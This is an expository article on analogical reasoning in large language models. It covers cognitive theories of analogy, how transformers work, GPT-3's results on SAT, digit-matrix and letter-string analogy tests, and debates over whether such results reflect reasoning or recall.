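# Unexpected analogical reasoning in large language models and the limits of understanding their internals

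## What analogical reasoning is and how language models work

Analogical reasoning means drawing conclusions about one situation from another that has the same pattern of relations, even when the things in the two situations look nothing alike. Charles Darwin reasoned this way from farm breeding to natural selection, and courts do it when they apply a precedent to a new case. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. In the early 2020s, researchers found that the largest of these models could solve analogy problems without being trained to do so. This surprised many people who study human reasoning, because analogy had long seemed to require mechanisms that such networks lack. Researchers still disagree about how far the ability extends, and they have identified only part of what produces it.

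### Source, target and mapping

Holyoak (2004), in *Analogy*, calls two situations analogous if they share a pattern of relationships among their elements although the elements themselves differ. The source is the more familiar situation, and the target is the one a person is trying to understand. A mapping matches the parts of the source to the parts of the target by the roles they play. Darwin's source had a farmer who chose which animals to breed, so the mapping left a gap in the target: what plays the farmer's role in nature? (A further analogy, with Malthus's account of human populations competing to survive, gave Darwin the answer.)

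*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) supplied the example that psychologists have used most. The target was a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The source was a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they are mined so that small groups can pass and a large force would set off the mines. The general splits the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they arrive together.

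| Role | Source: the fortress | Target: the tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | General | Doctor |
| With what | Army | Rays |
| What to overcome | Fortress in the centre of the country | Tumour inside the body |
| What to preserve | Army and nearby villages | Healthy tissue |
| Full force on one path | Sets off the mines | Destroys the tissue |
| Weak force on one path | Passes safely, cannot take the fortress | Harmless, leaves the tumour |
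| Available paths | Roads radiating from the fortress | Directions through the body (the puzzle never mentions them) |
| Solution | Small groups converge from many roads at once | Weak rays converge from many directions at once |

The two columns share a causal relation, even though a general does not resemble a doctor, or an army a ray. In both cases, only full force will succeed, but full force along one path destroys something that must survive, which rules out a direct attack. Splitting the force and reuniting it at the centre solves both problems.

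Gick and Holyoak pointed out a flaw in the match. The mines destroy the army, whereas the rays do the destroying, so the army and the rays have opposite roles. The roles match again if both situations are described more abstractly ("a full attack is impossible"). They suspected that the best description for solving a problem is the one that maximises the correspondences, since too much detail introduces mismatches and too little omits useful parallels.

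In their first experiment, all ten students who read this story, with a suggestion to use it, proposed converging rays, compared with none of the ten who read no story. Another ten read a version in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of them proposed opening a way through to the tumour, although the puzzle rules out an operation. Five of the ten who read no story also proposed this. The groups were small, but the results illustrate that an analogy can suggest a bad answer as readily as a good one.

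### Structure-mapping theory

The most influential account of what a mapping preserves is the psychologist Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983), which starts from the observation that counting shared features does not measure how good an analogy is. People don't consider 3:6::2:4 a better analogy than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because only the relation "twice as great as" matters.

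Gentner's theory sorts knowledge by its form:

- An attribute describes one thing: YELLOW(sun).
- A first-order relation connects two or more things: REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun).
- A higher-order relation connects whole statements: CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)].

Suppose objects b₁ and b₂ in the source correspond to t₁ and t₂ in the target. According to the theory, a reasoner then discards attributes such as A(b₁) and tries to map each relation R(b₁, b₂) to R(t₁, t₂). When relations compete, the reasoner favours those that belong to a system connected by higher-order relations. Gentner called this preference the systematicity principle.

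The comparison of an atom to the solar system shows the principle at work. People carry over "the sun is more massive than the planet" but not "the sun is hotter than the planet", though both are relations of the same form. Mass belongs to a system of mutual constraints. For the sun s and a planet p at distance R,

F = G·mₛ·mₚ / R² = mₚ·aₚ = mₛ·aₛ

where F is the force of attraction, G the gravitational constant, m mass and a acceleration. The atom obeys equations of the same shape, with electric charges replacing the masses in the force term. Reverse the masses and the sun would circle the planet. Temperature appears nowhere in the system, so it stays behind.

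The theory also distinguishes analogy from other kinds of similarity. When both attributes and relations match, as between two solar systems, the comparison is literal similarity. When only attributes match, as when a sunflower looks like the sun, it is mere appearance. The boundaries are gradual, so psychologists speak of near and far analogies. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, describe near analogies as those between similar domains and far analogies as those between disparate ones. People generally find near analogies easier, but near analogies are weaker evidence of reasoning because a solver may get them right on resemblance alone.

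Gentner's rules depend only on the structure of the knowledge, not on its content or the reasoner's purpose. Holyoak thought purpose mattered too. In an experiment by Spellman and Holyoak, students read about countries on two imaginary planets, including one country that was economically weak but militarily strong. Students who had been thinking about economics matched it to a poor country on the other planet, while those who had been thinking about armies matched it to a strong one. The structure supported both matches equally, so the students' goals must have determined which one they chose. The disagreement has since narrowed. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports general agreement that people align relations and match objects by role, and lists relevance to a goal among the criteria for judging the result.

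### The steps of an analogy

Psychologists usually distinguish several steps in analogical reasoning, which may overlap in practice. Retrieval finds a source in memory, and mapping lines it up with the target. Inference fills in what the target lacks, and Holyoak describes the basic operation as copying with substitution. For example, replacing the general with the doctor and the army with the rays turns "the general divides the army" into "the doctor divides the rays". Finally, abstraction keeps the common pattern without the particulars, such as a general idea of converging forces that can apply to a third case.

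People most often fail at retrieval. In a later experiment by Gick and Holyoak, students memorised the fortress story along with two irrelevant ones and then tried the tumour puzzle. With a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 (92%) found the converging-rays solution, compared with 3 of 15 (20%) without the hint. Much of the difficulty comes from the distance between the story's subject and the puzzle's. In a study by Mark Keane that Holyoak recounts, 88% of participants recalled a story about a surgeon and a brain tumour, but only 12% recalled the one about the general. Once reminded, about 86% solved the puzzle, whichever version they had read.

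Critics objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is unlike ordinary remembering. A study described by Gentner therefore used popular films that participants had already seen. Participants were asked to argue a case by analogy, and 70% drew on the film when the new case resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when only the relations matched. The gap is smaller than the one Keane found, but in the same direction.

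A four-term problem such as hand : finger :: foot : ? does not require retrieval, because it gives the source alongside the target. The same is true of a prompt that contains both the source and target stories. Success on such a test is evidence of mapping and inference, but does not show whether the solver would have thought of the source unaided.

### How a language model works

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions. Nothing in the next-token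 objective is specific to analogies.

Most language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to each list, so the list for a word such as "bank" can come to reflect the words before it. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation.

A standard layer has two parts. A feed-forward network processes each token's activation separately. Attention moves information between tokens, and it does so through many attention heads that work in parallel. (The smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, had twelve heads in each of twelve layers.) A head multiplies each activation by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares that token's query with the key of every token j up to and including i:

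wᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ. Another matrix converts this sum into an update to the token's activation. Queries and keys determine which tokens the head takes information from, and values determine what information it takes. In "the general split the army because he feared the mines", a head could match the query at "he" to the key at "general" and add information about the general to the activation at "he".

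Designs have since diversified. Kimi K3, an openly downloadable model from 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, uses full attention in only a quarter of its layers. The rest use a recurrent mechanism, which carries forward a running summary of the text.

Zero-shot performance means that a trained model solves a task with no training on it and no solved examples in the prompt. In-context learning means that the model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, given the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:", a capable model continues with "Nairobi".

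### Looking inside the model

Neither kind of success reveals how the model produced the answer. For that, researchers examine the activations directly.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read one piece of information from a model's activations, such as which relation connects two words. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it.

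Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in particular activations. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies selected activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. If copying the activations for "France" into the run about Japan's capital changes the answer from Tokyo to Paris, those activations carry information that affects the answer.

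Ablation means switching a component off, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measuring what the model can no longer do. A large drop in accuracy is evidence that the model needs the component, but a small drop is harder to interpret because other components may compensate.

### Why many expected networks to fail

The idea that neural networks might explain thought is older than language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes connectionism as a movement that attempts to explain intellectual abilities with networks of simple units joined by weights. Opponents of connectionism held that thinking requires symbols, meaning parts that keep their identity when combined in new ways.

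The best-known statement of that view is Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Their argument starts from a regularity they called systematicity, which is different from Gentner's principle. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A traveller memorising a phrase book, however, can learn any one phrase without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought lacks such gaps because the two thoughts about John and the girl consist of the same parts in different arrangements. If a network instead had one unit for "John as lover" and an unrelated unit for "John as loved", its design would not explain why a mind with one of these ideas also has the other.

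The problem is especially serious for analogy, because a mapping depends entirely on which element fills which role. In an example from Holyoak, swapping the nouns in "dog bit man" keeps the same words but makes the man the biter. A system that cannot tell the two sentences apart cannot map either one correctly. Holyoak judged that traditional connectionist models, which had no way to bind elements to roles, "fail to capture even the most basic aspects of analogical inference".

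A related objection concerned rules that apply to any input. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, noted that people who are told "if glork then frum", and then that glork holds, infer frum without having met either word. Marcus argued that the networks then popular could not extend such universal rules beyond the space of their training examples. The simplest case is copying, f(x) = x. Marcus (2003) favoured it as a test because every new input requires a new output, so memorising past answers doesn't help. A simple network that has learned to copy only binary numbers ending in 0 has never had to produce a final 1, and may well fail on the first number that needs one.

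These critics mainly disputed the claim that a network could do without symbols altogether. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, and Marcus suggested that an architecture that did so might escape the limit. Neither argument ruled out that training alone could produce something similar, a possibility that matters more now that researchers have reported symbol-like mechanisms inside language models.

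Researchers who studied analogy were also doubtful. In *Analogy--Watershed or Waterloo?*, a paper for a neural-network conference in the early 1990s, Gentner and Markman considered what a network would need to align two situations without explicit symbols. Comparing activation vectors might be enough if the vectors were as similar as the structures they represented. No network at the time met this condition, and they were "pessimistic" that anyone would develop one, though they left the possibility open.

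## Reports of analogical ability that surprised researchers

The first prominent result came from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), in which OpenAI tested its model GPT-3 on dozens of tasks without training it on any of them. One task was a set of 374 analogy questions of a kind the SAT, an American college entrance exam, included until 2005. The researchers chose these questions because the format is unusual in ordinary text. Each question gives a pair of words and asks which of five other pairs has the same relation. For "audacious is to boldness", the right choice is "sanctimonious is to hypocrisy", because in both pairs the adjective describes someone who shows the quality the noun names. "Anonymous is to identity" is wrong because an anonymous person's identity is missing.

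| Solver | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, several solved examples in the prompt | 65.2% |
| GPT-3, one solved example | 59.1% |
| College applicants, average | 57% |
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 53.7% |
| Random guessing | 20% |

Whether GPT-3 beat the applicants therefore depends on the prompt. Brown and colleagues thought the fairest comparison with people was to give the model one example, or sometimes none, and under those conditions it scored about the same as the applicants. With 374 questions, one standard error is roughly 2.5 percentage points, so neither the slightly lower zero-shot score nor the slightly higher one-example score is clearly different from the applicants' 57%.

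The human average of 57% is also an estimate, since nobody had given these 374 questions to a sample of applicants. Peter Turney's *Similarity of Semantic Relations* (2006) explains that 57% was the average on all verbal SAT questions, only some of which were analogies. Turney assumed that the analogies were about as hard as the rest, but noted that they may have been somewhat harder.

Turney's own program, Latent Relational Analysis, had already scored about 57% by comparing the phrases that join each pair of words in a large collection of text. *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (2021), a comparison of language models on analogy questions, pointed out that zero-shot GPT-3 failed to beat this older program. Turney had designed his program to compare relations, so the new finding in 2020 was that a model built only to continue text could also match applicants on the test.

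Brown and colleagues did not call the score surprising. Earlier work had shown prediction error falling smoothly as models grew, and they thought it plausible that the ability to pick up tasks from a prompt would grow similarly. This expectation was about tasks in general rather than analogy, but the SAT results fitted it. The full model scored over 10% better than a version with 13 billion weights, and it gained from solved examples in a way that smaller versions did not.

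### The reaction of psychologists at UCLA

Taylor Webb, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had studied analogy for years, gave GPT-3 abstract problems in early 2022. *Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) quotes Webb as saying, "It completely upended everything I would have predicted." Webb was used to building neural networks with special components for reasoning, and GPT-3 had none.

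In a systematic study, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Keith Holyoak, Webb and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did as well as students or better on several kinds of problem. Holyoak, who had harshly judged the connectionist models of 2004, said the team was "extremely surprised" by the results in a newspaper interview that GovTech ran as *UCLA Tests Whether ChatGPT Is Smarter Than College Students*. In a passage quoted by the blog Ethical Psychology, the team wrote that the results are "extremely surprising" because of a common view that neural networks lack people's ability to robustly generalise what they learn to new problems.

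None of the three had built GPT-3 or could look inside it, but they could compare it with the group's own computer model of analogy, which was based on theories of human thought. Holyoak told Ober, in the UCLA press release *GPT-3 can reason about as well as a college student*, that this model had remained the best at analogy problems until December 2022. Then Webb got the latest version of GPT-3, "and it was as good or better". Lu was surprised that a system trained to predict words could reason at all, and that its mistakes resembled the students'.

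Their surprise is more informative than a casual user's because they had a theory of what analogy requires and a program based on it, and then saw a model built without that theory catch up. Still, they had based their expectations largely on experience with much smaller networks. Their surprise is therefore better evidence that those expectations were wrong than that GPT-3 reasoned as people do, a question Holyoak left open.

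### Hinton's compost heap

The best-known single example comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who began working on neural networks in 1972. He has described it in several interviews, including one from 2025 that The Singju Post transcribed. Hinton asked GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, when the model could not yet search the web. He was an outsider too, having worked half-time for Google from 2013 to 2023.

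GPT-4 began with the differences: the two processes have very different timescales and release very different amounts of energy. Then it gave the similarity. A compost heap generates heat faster as it gets hotter, and a bomb produces neutrons faster as it produces more neutrons, so both are chain reactions. In the simplest approximation, both follow

dx/dt = kx

where x is the excess heat in one case and the number of neutrons in the other, and k sets the speed. The equation has the same form for both, with an enormously larger k for the bomb. This is a far analogy, and what carries over is a causal relation in which a quantity speeds up its own growth.

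Hinton thinks most people could not answer the question, and that GPT-4 could because of how it had to store its knowledge. He estimates that the model had about a trillion connections, against 100 trillion in a human brain, yet held thousands of times more knowledge than any one person. Training had to compress that knowledge to fit it in, and one way to compress is to find what different things have in common. If a network must store n kinds of chain reaction, each with c numbers for the general pattern and d numbers for its own details, storing them separately takes n(c + d) numbers. Storing the pattern only once takes c + nd, which saves (n − 1)c. Hinton concludes that large models have probably found many analogies that people have never noticed.

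Hinton's theory is plausible, but the compost heap example is weak evidence for it. If he is right, GPT-4 formed this analogy during training and answered using a shared pattern stored in its weights. But it may equally well have worked out the mapping when it read the question, or its training text may have contained a similar comparison, which a lack of web access does not rule out. The question also named both things to be compared and implied that they were alike, so GPT-4 did not have to find a comparison itself.

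Hinton presented the answer as an illustration and expressed no surprise at it, which fits a long-held view that analogy comes naturally to systems that represent things as long lists of numbers. Hinton argued for this view in a 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, recalling that analogy had puzzled Allen Newell, a founder of the symbolic approach to AI. Hinton's example was a forced choice between saying that all cats are female and all dogs are male, or the reverse. Logic cannot settle it, but many people find the first option more natural. Hinton's explanation is that, in our culture, the features people associate with cats are closer to those they associate with women. Hinton also remarked that transformers have a built-in operation for comparing two vectors, which simple early networks lacked. That resembles the route Gentner and Markman had considered. But the cat example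 depends on overall resemblance, so it does not explain how a network would match a heap to a bomb by their causal structure.

Hinton was surprised by how much neural networks improved with size alone. In a podcast interview, Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he recalled that his student Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, kept insisting that bigger networks would work better. Hinton thought this was "a bit of a copout" but now thinks Sutskever was basically right. Around 2011, he, Sutskever and another student, James Martens, built a network that predicted Wikipedia text one character at a time. "We were always amazed at how well it worked," Hinton said. This is a first-hand account of developers' surprise at their own model, but it concerns the network's apparent understanding of text rather than analogy.

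Most of the recorded surprise about analogy itself comes from researchers outside the companies that built the models. One likely reason is that psychologists held theories on which such networks should fail, whereas developers had watched performance improve with size on many tasks at once. Technical papers also rarely dwell on their authors' feelings, so the calm tone of the GPT-3 paper is only weak evidence of what its authors felt. (Whether anyone could have forecast the ability is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

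### Number theory in a geometry problem

By 2026 the striking examples included unsolved problems in mathematics. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows, so the number rises barely faster than n. The model constructed ever larger sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for a fixed ε above zero. According to The Decoder, the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin put the gain at roughly 1% for each doubling of the number of points, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.014.

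In a comment that OpenAI published with the result, the mathematician Noga Alon wrote that the construction and its analysis "apply fairly sophisticated tools from algebraic number theory". The connection to geometry is easier to see if each point is treated as a complex number. Points p and q are then one unit apart exactly when |p − q| = 1. Suppose U is a set of numbers of magnitude 1 that contains −u whenever it contains u, and S is a set of points in which adding a member of U to a point usually gives another point of S. Each point of S then has about |U| neighbours at distance one, so S contains about |S|·|U|/2 unit distances. The geometric question becomes how to find many suitable numbers of magnitude 1. As Alon, Timothy Gowers and seven other mathematicians explain in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one starting point of the proof is a way to find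 a large set of such numbers in a number field, an extension of the rational numbers.

The same nine mathematicians trace the crucial ideas, at least in retrospect, to earlier work by number theorists, so the model did not invent its tools. Alon had already remarked that problems like this one are closely connected to deep questions in number theory, and even the older construction, a rescaled square grid, relies on counting the ways to write a whole number as a sum of two squares. Alon's description supports a transfer of tools between neighbouring fields, but it doesn't show whether the model noticed a shared structure, as Darwin did with breeding, or tried known theorems until some of them worked.

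People played a limited part in the discovery. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. The nine mathematicians who then streamlined the proof report that the model produced the original argument in one shot.

Alon called it surprising that the conjecture was false, which is surprise at the mathematics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof the first autonomous AI result "that I find exciting in itself" (quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem*, 2026). OpenAI had given selected mathematicians early access and published their reactions, so these are not a random sample of opinion. Gowers admitted a failed forecast more clearly in August, after OpenAI announced solutions to ten more major problems. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026),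 he wrote that he had not necessarily expected to live to see one of them solved, a question in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. His remark is about how soon the solution came, not about transfer between fields.

### What a single striking answer can show

The compost heap answer is enough to refute the claim that language models never produce a sound explanation of a far analogy. Anecdotes like this are much weaker evidence of how often models succeed, because people retell the good answers and forget the rest. If a model answered only one in ten such questions correctly, someone who tried twenty would still have an 88% chance of getting at least one correct answer (1 − 0.9²⁰).

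Nor can the answer alone separate reasoning from recall. What matters is how much more likely the answer is under one explanation than under the other:

P(reasoning | answer) / P(recall | answer) = [P(answer | reasoning) / P(answer | recall)] × [P(reasoning) / P(recall)]

A model that works out the chain reaction and a model that has read about it would probably both give the answer Hinton received. The first ratio on the right is then close to one, so the answer, however impressive, should barely change a reader's belief about which kind of model gave it.

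Changing the question can help distinguish reasoning from recall, because the two should then produce different results. Heaven describes a case from 2023 in which Microsoft researchers asked GPT-4 for a stable way to stack nine eggs and a few other objects, including a laptop, and got a sensible plan that put the laptop on top of the eggs. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell then tried a marshmallow, a toothpick, some pudding and a full glass of water, and GPT-4 proposed balancing the glass on the marshmallow. Mitchell's test is also a single anecdote, about a model that others have long since overtaken, but the two results together show that the first answer was weak evidence of reasoning.

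Comparing a model's results on older and newer problems is another way to check whether it is relying on memory. Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It solved all ten problems posted before 2021 and none of the ten posted after 2021, when its training text ended. Unless the newer problems were much harder, this suggests that GPT-4 remembered solutions to the older ones.

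Developers can also search the training text for test problems. Brown and colleagues looked for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems in GPT-3's training data and found only 17, which suggests that the model had not memorized most of the answers. It also often failed to carry a 1, a mistake more typical of calculation than of looking up an answer. The evidence is less clear for the SAT analogies. Turney notes that 190 of the 374 questions came from a published collection of official tests. Brown and colleagues' general check for overlap between tests and training data did not flag the analogies, but it looked for matching runs of words and could have missed a discussion of the same word pairs in different wording.

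The unit distance proof is stronger evidence on this point than any of the earlier examples, because nobody had found a solution before, so the model couldn't have read one. But it could still have recalled every ingredient of the proof, and a single proof doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Ordinary analogies have easy answers, and people have written about almost everything, so researchers need to test them with many problems designed to be new. Webb therefore created a set from scratch by turning the shapes in a visual intelligence test into rows of digits.

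## The GPT-3 experiments of 2023

Webb's digit problems became the first of four tests in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which the UCLA team released in December 2022 and published in a journal in 2023. The other three used strings of letters, pairs of words and short stories. In a few informal trials, the team also asked GPT-3 to solve practical problems by analogy. The model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on computer code and then on people's ratings of its answers. It is now outdated, but other researchers have since given the same tasks to newer models.

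### Digit matrices

Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from 1938, shows a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last cell empty. The solver works out which rules the shapes follow and picks the missing cell. Digit matrices follow the same kinds of rules, with digits in place of shapes:

| Rule | Meaning | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same digit runs down each column or along each row | [5] [1] [9] / [5] [1] [9] / [5] [1] [?] | 9 |
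| Distribution-of-3 | Each row or column has the same three digits in a different order | [6] [2] [4] / [2] [4] [6] / [4] [6] [?] | 2 |
| Progression | Digits rise or fall by 1 or 2 | [3] [5] [7] / [1] [3] [5] / [5] [7] [?] | 9 |
| Logic (here OR) | One column or row combines the digits of the other two | [7] [7 4] [4] / [9 7] [9 7 4 8] [4 8] / [9] [9 8] [?] | 8 |

Two other logic rules are AND, which keeps only the digits that two cells share, and XOR, which keeps those that appear in one cell but not the other. A logic problem uses a single rule. The other rules can be combined, with each one governing a different position inside the cells. The paper's main example has three:

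| Row | First cell | Second cell | Third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 5 9 3 | 8 9 2 | 1 9 7 |
| Second row | 8 4 7 | 1 4 3 | 5 4 2 |
| Last row | 1 2 2 | 5 2 7 | ? |

1. The left digits are 5, 8, 1 in the first row and 8, 1, 5 in the second. This is a distribution-of-3, and the last row already has 1 and 5, so the missing digit is 8.
2. The middle digits are constant along each row (9, then 4, then 2), so the missing digit is 2.
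3. The right digits are 3, 2, 7 and then 7, 3, 2, another distribution-of-3. The last row has 2 and 7, so the missing digit is 3.

The answer is 8 2 3. The complete rows are the sources and the last row is the target, and a digit's role depends on its position. One wrong option, 5 2 7, repeats the neighbouring cell, and another, 5 2 3, has two of the three digits right.

GPT-3 received each matrix as plain text ending with the opening bracket of the empty cell, without instructions or solved examples. Whatever it wrote before the next closing bracket counted as its answer. The digits had to be in the right order, except in logic problems. GPT-3 attempted 1,280 problems, 40 of each of 32 kinds. Forty UCLA students solved one problem of each kind, after reading instructions and an easy example. They typed an answer to each problem and then chose from eight options. (The researchers excluded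 three more students who got nearly everything wrong and seemed to answer at random, which made the comparison slightly harder for GPT-3.)

GPT-3 did better than the average student on every type of problem. The researchers measured its lead with an odds ratio,

OR = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

where p₁ is GPT-3's chance of a correct answer and p₂ is a student's chance on the same type of problem. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio was 1.88 for generated answers (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.91) and 6.27 for multiple choice (3.28 to 11.99). On a problem that a student has a 50% chance of solving, these ratios would give GPT-3 a 65% and an 86% chance. Even so, the best student solved every problem.

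The multiple-choice result is harder to interpret, because students compared eight options on a screen, whereas the researchers calculated which option GPT-3 rated the most probable continuation. Generated answers allow a cleaner comparison, and Lewis and Mitchell (2024) replicated that result in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* with people recruited online and with GPT-3's successors. People solved 71.5% of the problems, GPT-3.5 81.3% and GPT-4 81.0%, an odds ratio of about 1.7 in the models' favor. The online participants did better than the UCLA students, so the models' lead did not depend on a weak comparison group.

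GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same kinds of problems. Across the 32 kinds, their accuracies had a modest correlation of 0.39, which means that one set of scores accounts for about 15% of the variation in the other. Both did worse when a two-rule problem included a progression, when the rules in a three-rule problem were all different, and when matching digits in a logic problem appeared in different positions from cell to cell. Webb and colleagues saw the last effect as a sign of a human-like mapping process, since people also map more easily when more clues support the correct match.

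However, GPT-3 depended much more than the students did on having the matching digits lined up. Shifting the positions of the digits multiplied the students' odds of success by 0.52 and GPT-3's by 0.06. A solver who got 90% of the aligned problems right would get 82% of the shifted ones right at the students' ratio, but only 35% at GPT-3's.

In a second experiment, GPT-3 and another 47 students worked through problems in order of difficulty, from one rule to five. The researchers added each problem and GPT-3's chosen answer to the prompt for the next one. Accuracy hardly fell even at five rules, which suggests that both GPT-3 and the students carried over what they had inferred from the easy problems. But the order also misled them. Both did worse on progressions when these came straight after distribution-of-3 problems than when the order was random. In the progression in the table above,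 a solver who expects the same three digits in every row will complete 5, 7 with 3 instead of 9, and only the 1 in the second row contradicts that expectation.

Because the researchers invented the format, GPT-3 cannot have memorised the answers, although its training text must have contained many number sequences. But the format spares GPT-3 the step of picking out shapes and sizes from an image, which people must do in Raven's test, because text is already divided into units. This step may matter little for people, who had very similar error rates on the two tests.

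### Letter strings

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies as a simplified setting for studying how people make analogies. In an easy one, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the task is to change i j k l in the same way. The last letter of the first string moves one step along the alphabet, from d to e, so most people change l to m and answer i j k m.

Webb and colleagues wrote new problems using six transformations. Besides replacing the last letter with its successor, these were:

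- replacing the first letter with its predecessor (b c d e → a c d e)
- extending the sequence (a b c d → a b c d e)
- removing a repeated letter (a b b c d e → a b c d e)
- replacing a letter that does not belong (a b c w e → a b c d e)
- sorting the letters (a d c b e → a b c d e)

They then made the target less like the source by applying up to three of six generalisations:

| Generalisation | Example of a target |
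|---|---|
| Letters become numbers | 1 2 3 4 |
| Each letter becomes a group | i i j j k k l l |
| The target is longer | i j k l m n o p |
| The order is reversed | l k j i |
| An x follows each letter | i x j x k x l x |
| The steps are larger | i k m o |

Lewis and Mitchell give a hard example that combines doubled letters, interleaved x's and a reversed sequence: a b c → a b d; l l x k k x j j x i i x → ?. Ignoring each x and treating each pair as one letter leaves l k j i, which is part of the alphabet in reverse. A solver could match c with l, the letter that comes latest in the alphabet, and change it to m, which gives m m x k k x j j x i i x. But a solver could also match c with i, the letter in the last position, and continue the backward order to h, which gives l l x k k x j j x h h x. Letter-string problems have no single correct answer, and as Lewis and Mitchell point out, the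 UCLA team relied on its own intuitions about which answers to count.

Fifty-seven students attempted 28 problems each, and GPT-3 attempted 300 at each level of difficulty. GPT-3 did better overall, with an odds ratio of 1.76 (1.34 to 2.31), mainly because of its lead on problems with no generalisation. Each added generalisation multiplied GPT-3's odds of success by 0.51 and the students' by 0.66, so GPT-3's accuracy fell faster as the target grew less like the source.

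GPT-3 and the students made errors on similar problems, with a correlation of 0.7, much higher than for the digit matrices. The test combined six transformations with up to three of six generalisations, giving 6 × (1 + 6 + 15 + 20) = 252 kinds of problem, but the correlation covers only the 41 kinds that had enough answers from both GPT-3 and the students. Kinds with several generalisations were the most likely to be excluded, so the correlation provides little evidence about the hardest problems.

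Some extra problems replaced the target letters with words, as in a b c → a b d; cold cool warm → ?, where the answer is "hot". Others used coins, playing cards or units of time. GPT-3 did well on these too, though its performance varied more between transformations. The researchers inferred that it had an abstract notion of "the next one" that applied to temperatures as well as letters.

GPT-3's scores also depended on the wording of the prompt. It did best when the problem appeared in brackets after the phrase "Let's try to complete the pattern:". Accuracy fell when the researchers removed that phrase or wrote the problem as an unfinished if-then sentence, but in both cases it stayed within one standard deviation of the students' average. The students also had help, since they read instructions and saw a solved example first.

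GPT-3's lead over people is less secure here than for the digit matrices. Lewis and Mitchell obtained similar scores from GPT-3 on the same types of problem, but their online participants were more accurate than the UCLA students on problems that involved no generalisation, where GPT-3 had most of its advantage. They also found that the models did much worse than people on simple problems with altered alphabets, which the next section examines.

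### Word analogies

The UCLA team collected every set of four-term analogy problems it knew of that came with human scores. The team's own Verbal Analogy Test covers categories, functions, opposites and synonyms. A set by the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Georgia Nigro adds ordered terms, as in month : year :: inch : foot. The collection also includes the 374 SAT questions that OpenAI had used in 2020 and a set by Lara Jones and colleagues that separates near analogies from far ones.

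| Problem set | Problems | People compared | GPT-3's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Verbal Analogy Test | 80 | 57 adults recruited online | As good or better |
| Sternberg and Nigro | 200 | 20 Yale students | As good or better |
| SAT questions | 374 | Estimated average of applicants | Better |
| Jones and colleagues | 120 | 241 Wayne State students | Slightly worse |

GPT-3 did not write its answers to these problems. The researchers appended each choice to the problem in turn and read off the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to the choice's tokens t₁ to tₙ. They then took the average logarithm,

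score = (1/n) Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | problem, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

and counted the choice with the highest score as GPT-3's answer. Averaging keeps long answers from losing merely because they are long. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities 0.2 and 0.9 scores (ln 0.2 + ln 0.9)/2 ≈ −0.86. A one-token answer with probability 0.3 scores ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 and loses, although its total probability is higher (0.3 against 0.18). Each problem and GPT-3's choice then stayed in the prompt for the next problem, to imitate a person working through a test.

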